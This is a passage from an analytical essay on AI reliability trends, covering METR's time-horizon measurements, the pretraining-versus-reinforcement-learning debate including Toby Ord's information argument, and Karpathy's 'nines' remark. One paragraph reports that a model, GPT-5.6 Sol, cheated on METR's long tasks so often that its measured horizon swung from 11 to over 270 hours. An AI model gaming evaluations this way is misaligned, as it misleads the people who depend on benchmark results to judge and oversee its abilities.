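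The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. By ryan_greenblatt's estimates, the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Progress therefore sped up while OpenAI supposedly kept its old base model, although other companies' larger pretraining runs contributed to the same trend.

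A 50% horizon also combines tasks that a model always fails with tasks that it fails only sometimes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The ceiling argument predicts many tasks with consistent success or consistent failure, but a model with a 39% chance of success on a task would still fail all six attempts about 5% of the time.

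### Why the data hardly reach the second nine

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but going from 50% to 80% reliability cuts failures by a factor of 2.5, while going from 80% to 99% cuts them by a factor of 20.

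The answer depends heavily on the curve's shape where data are sparse. The table extends Mythos Preview's 80% horizon in two ways. One follows METR's fitted curve, and the other assumes the model has the same small chance of failing in every minute of the task.

| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant chance of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes | 8 minutes |
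| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 50 seconds |

Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents a model in which tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A few very hard tasks pull down the average, which makes the 80% horizon about ten times shorter than METR's. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects most of this variation because they fit it to every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's.

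Scoring errors, which make high success rates on other agent benchmarks hard to interpret, also affect METR's longest tasks. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cheated so often that its 50% horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success.

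Horizons seem to be much shorter on everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with figures from inside Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Extrapolating from benchmarks gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, while Naam's comparison implies about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of that work may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Staff may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

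### The larger runs of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), the model's training run was the company's largest so far, and pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. The number of GPUs alone isn't enough to calculate the run's compute, which also depends on the type of GPU and how long they ran.

If pretraining had been holding OpenAI back, a much larger run should have brought a noticeable improvement. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. The index doesn't measure reliability, so these scores can't be converted into nines of reliability.

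METR published new time horizons in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's summary of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Astra's horizon is close to what the earlier trend predicts, since starting from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April and doubling every 129 days gives about 39 hours in early September. The task sets differ and the intervals are wide, but the larger run did not obviously put Astra ahead of the trend.

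GPT-5.4 solved more of the Thinkingbox office tasks at least once, but Astra had more tasks that it solved on every attempt. We would expect the opposite if extra pretraining mainly adds coverage. But Astra's post-training presumably changed as well, and outsiders can't separate the two effects without tests of its base model.

Pretraining may also become more important again. Kourabi and Patel say that Qwen's developers spend only about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining. A developer in that position can increase post-training compute twentyfold before it equals pretraining compute. After that, post-training compute can grow only as fast as the total budget unless it takes compute away from pretraining, so the rapid gains developers got from the same base model in 2024 and 2025 may slow.

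### A millionth as much information

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general case for pretraining in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compares the most a model could learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning (RL).

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model well into pretraining can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned. As a rough check, Ord takes GPT-4 to have about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and about 10¹³ tokens of training data. Dividing the bits by the tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

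In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ord guesses that a long agent task takes about a million output tokens, which gives

1 bit / 1,000,000 tokens = 0.000001 bits per token

or roughly a three-millionth of the pretraining figure. For a 10,000-token mathematics answer, the limit is 0.0001 bits per token.

The limit is even lower for a reliable model, because it learns little from a success that was nearly certain. If the chance of success is p, the average information in the reward is

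−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when a model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits at 90%, 0.08 at 99% and 0.011 at 99.9%. Ord raises this decline as a possible obstacle to training models to the reliability above 99% that many practical uses require.

These are upper limits, as Ord stresses, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt. Much of the information in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, is also of little use, while the success or failure of an attempt is nearly always relevant to the task.

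The main reply is that choosing among things a model can already do takes very little information. Picking one strategy out of a million takes 20 bits. Learning the right choice for each of 1,000 kinds of task would take 20,000 bits, or at least 20,000 attempts. If each attempt uses a million tokens, the total is 20 billion tokens, about 0.2% of Ord's figure for GPT-4's training data. Real training is far less efficient, but it could use about 500 times as many tokens before reaching that figure. A model that completes a task 60% of the time already has a method that works, and may only need to use it more consistently.

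This reply supports post-training as a source of reliability, but it assumes that the model already has good strategies to choose from. Ord's calculation therefore supports the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's breadth, but doesn't show that pretraining sets the pace on tasks that developers deliberately train for. In the chess experiments, more pretraining data also made reinforcement learning more productive, which counts in pretraining's favour.

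Ord suggests that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skill, and expected progress to become less general as developers relied on it more. METR's November results fit that expectation. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but did worse on those that need judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A broader pretrained base may matter more for this kind of work, which is hard to reward automatically.

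### The same work for every nine

Karpathy made the remark about nines in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, drawing on about five years of work on self-driving cars at Tesla. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. He roughly estimated that the team achieved two or three nines in those years.

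The remark amounts to a simple formula:

nines = starting nines + W / w

where W is the work done so far and w is the work that each nine takes. Nothing in it depends on what the work consists of. Suppose one company increases pretraining compute tenfold every year and gains half a nine each time. Another keeps its base model, increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold every year to find ever rarer failures, and also gains half a nine. Both need two years per nine, and their charts of reliability over time look identical.

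METR's trend implies a steady pace of this kind if its fitted curve holds at high success rates. With the slope fitted to Mythos Preview, a tenfold longer horizon adds about 0.8 nines on a task of fixed length. If horizons double every 129 days, they grow tenfold in about 14 months, so each nine takes about 17 or 18 months. The 129-day estimate covers the period since 2023, during which OpenAI was reportedly reusing GPT-4o and Google was enlarging its pretraining runs, so the pace doesn't reveal which approach produced it.
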